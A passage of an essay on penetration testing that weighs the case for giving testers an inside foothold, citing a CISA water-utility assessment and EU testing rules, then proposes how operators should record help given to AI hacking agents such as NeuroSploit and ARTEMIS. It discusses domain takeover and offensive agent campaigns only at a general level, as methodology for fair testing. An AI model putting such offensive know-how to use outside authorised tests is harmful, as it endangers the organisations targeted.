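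The other reason to give testers access is to test inner defences. At the water utility, for example, CISA could infer almost nothing about password storage from the defenders' quick response. If CISA had stopped when they isolated the last workstation, it would have given the utility an excellent result and missed a readable password that led to control of its domain.

Critics object that supplied access skips controls that may work. At the utility, the defenders had just shown that they could remove an intruder, and the supplied machine let the intruder back in. The domain takeover that followed is evidence of what happens if detection fails, but not that it would fail.

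That is a good reason not to count the takeover as a successful attack from outside, but not a good reason to avoid running the test. Three isolations out of three offer limited reassurance, because as a simple count they are compatible with a success rate as low as 29% (the lower end of the exact 95% interval), and all three came from the same phishing campaign. Isolation in 20 minutes may also be too slow against a faster attacker. NeuroSploit took control of a domain on GOAD in 12.4 minutes, less time than the utility's slowest isolation took, although GOAD is much easier to attack than a well-run utility should be.

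A harder objection is that the organisers may supply a foothold that no attacker would get. A test account might lack the second factor that every real employee uses, or the supplied laptop might have its security software switched off. An administrator's account would make the rest of the test easy, and the organisers would learn little about the usual consequences of phishing.

CISA largely avoided this problem because its team had already gained access to three workstations, and the supplied machine gave it similar access. European testers who never get in have no earlier access to match, but they can use research done before the attack. An outside company reports what it can find out about the bank, including employees' usernames and passwords and information for sale on criminal markets. If it finds a working password for a branch employee, the testers can easily justify being given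 an account with that employee's permissions. If it finds no working password, a standard staff account is still a reasonable choice for a bank with thousands of employees, since an attacker needs only one of them to make a mistake.

Critics can fairly object that a single foothold is only one of many an attacker might gain. A branch employee's laptop and a supplier's remote login may lead to different systems. Organisers with enough time could give testers several footholds in turn and report the results for each separately. They should also leave second-factor authentication and security software in place, or record that they removed them.

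The two sides disagree mostly about how likely an attacker is to gain a first foothold. For a large organisation whose staff receive email from strangers all day, that chance is high enough over several years to make testing from the inside well worth the cost. The critics have a stronger case where very few people or machines can connect to a system. At the water utility, the barrier around the industrial network was probably the most important protection. If CISA had supplied a second foothold behind that barrier, its testers might have found serious flaws in the control systems, but the utility would still have needed to know how often an attacker could get that far.

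### Recording a leg-up for an AI agent

The EU regulation has no provision on AI agents, and its rules for testers are written for people. An outside team normally needs a manager with at least five years' experience and at least two other testers with two years each, and it must provide CVs, references and proof of insurance. If a bank uses its own staff, they must have worked there, or for a technology provider in the same group, for the past 12 months. An agent can't meet these conditions, so it would have to work as a tool for a qualified team. The reporting rules cover the whole test, so the team would presumably have to record help given to the agent as it would for a person.

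Outside such tests, the operators of AI agents can borrow the same practice. A useful record would contain:

- what the agent received, and whether it was information or access
- when it received the help, in hours and in tokens used
- what it had tried by then, and who approved the help
- which of its later findings depended on it

The deadline matters as much for an agent as for a bank's testers. If an operator steps in when the agent seems stuck, the result depends partly on how long the operator was willing to wait. A rule set in advance, such as "supply an account after ten hours without a login", lets other researchers repeat the test and compare agents fairly.

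Operators also need to record help given partway through a run, such as the tunnel that Cairn's agents received during the campaign against East Asian universities. Hints like those ARTEMIS received also count as help, even though they provide no new access.

Findings that depend on a leg-up should be easier to identify when the tester is an agent rather than a person, because the agent's scaffold can log every command. The scaffold could label the supplied account as a leg-up and apply the same label to anything the agent obtained with it. If the account opened a shared folder, the folder contained a service password and that password opened the payment system, all three would carry the label, but a flaw the agent had found earlier from the internet would not. The labels would miss some cases, such as when the agent reads a useful address in an internal file and later uses it without the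 supplied account, so a person should still check the important findings.

In a laboratory, researchers can also save the state of the agent and the simulated network when the agent gets stuck, then make 20 copies, which is impossible with a human team. They can give ten copies an account and let the other ten continue without one. If nine of the ten with an account reach the goal and none of the others do, the account almost certainly made the difference. If six of the copies without an account also reach it after another day's work, the agent mainly needed more time, and the deadline for the leg-up was too early.
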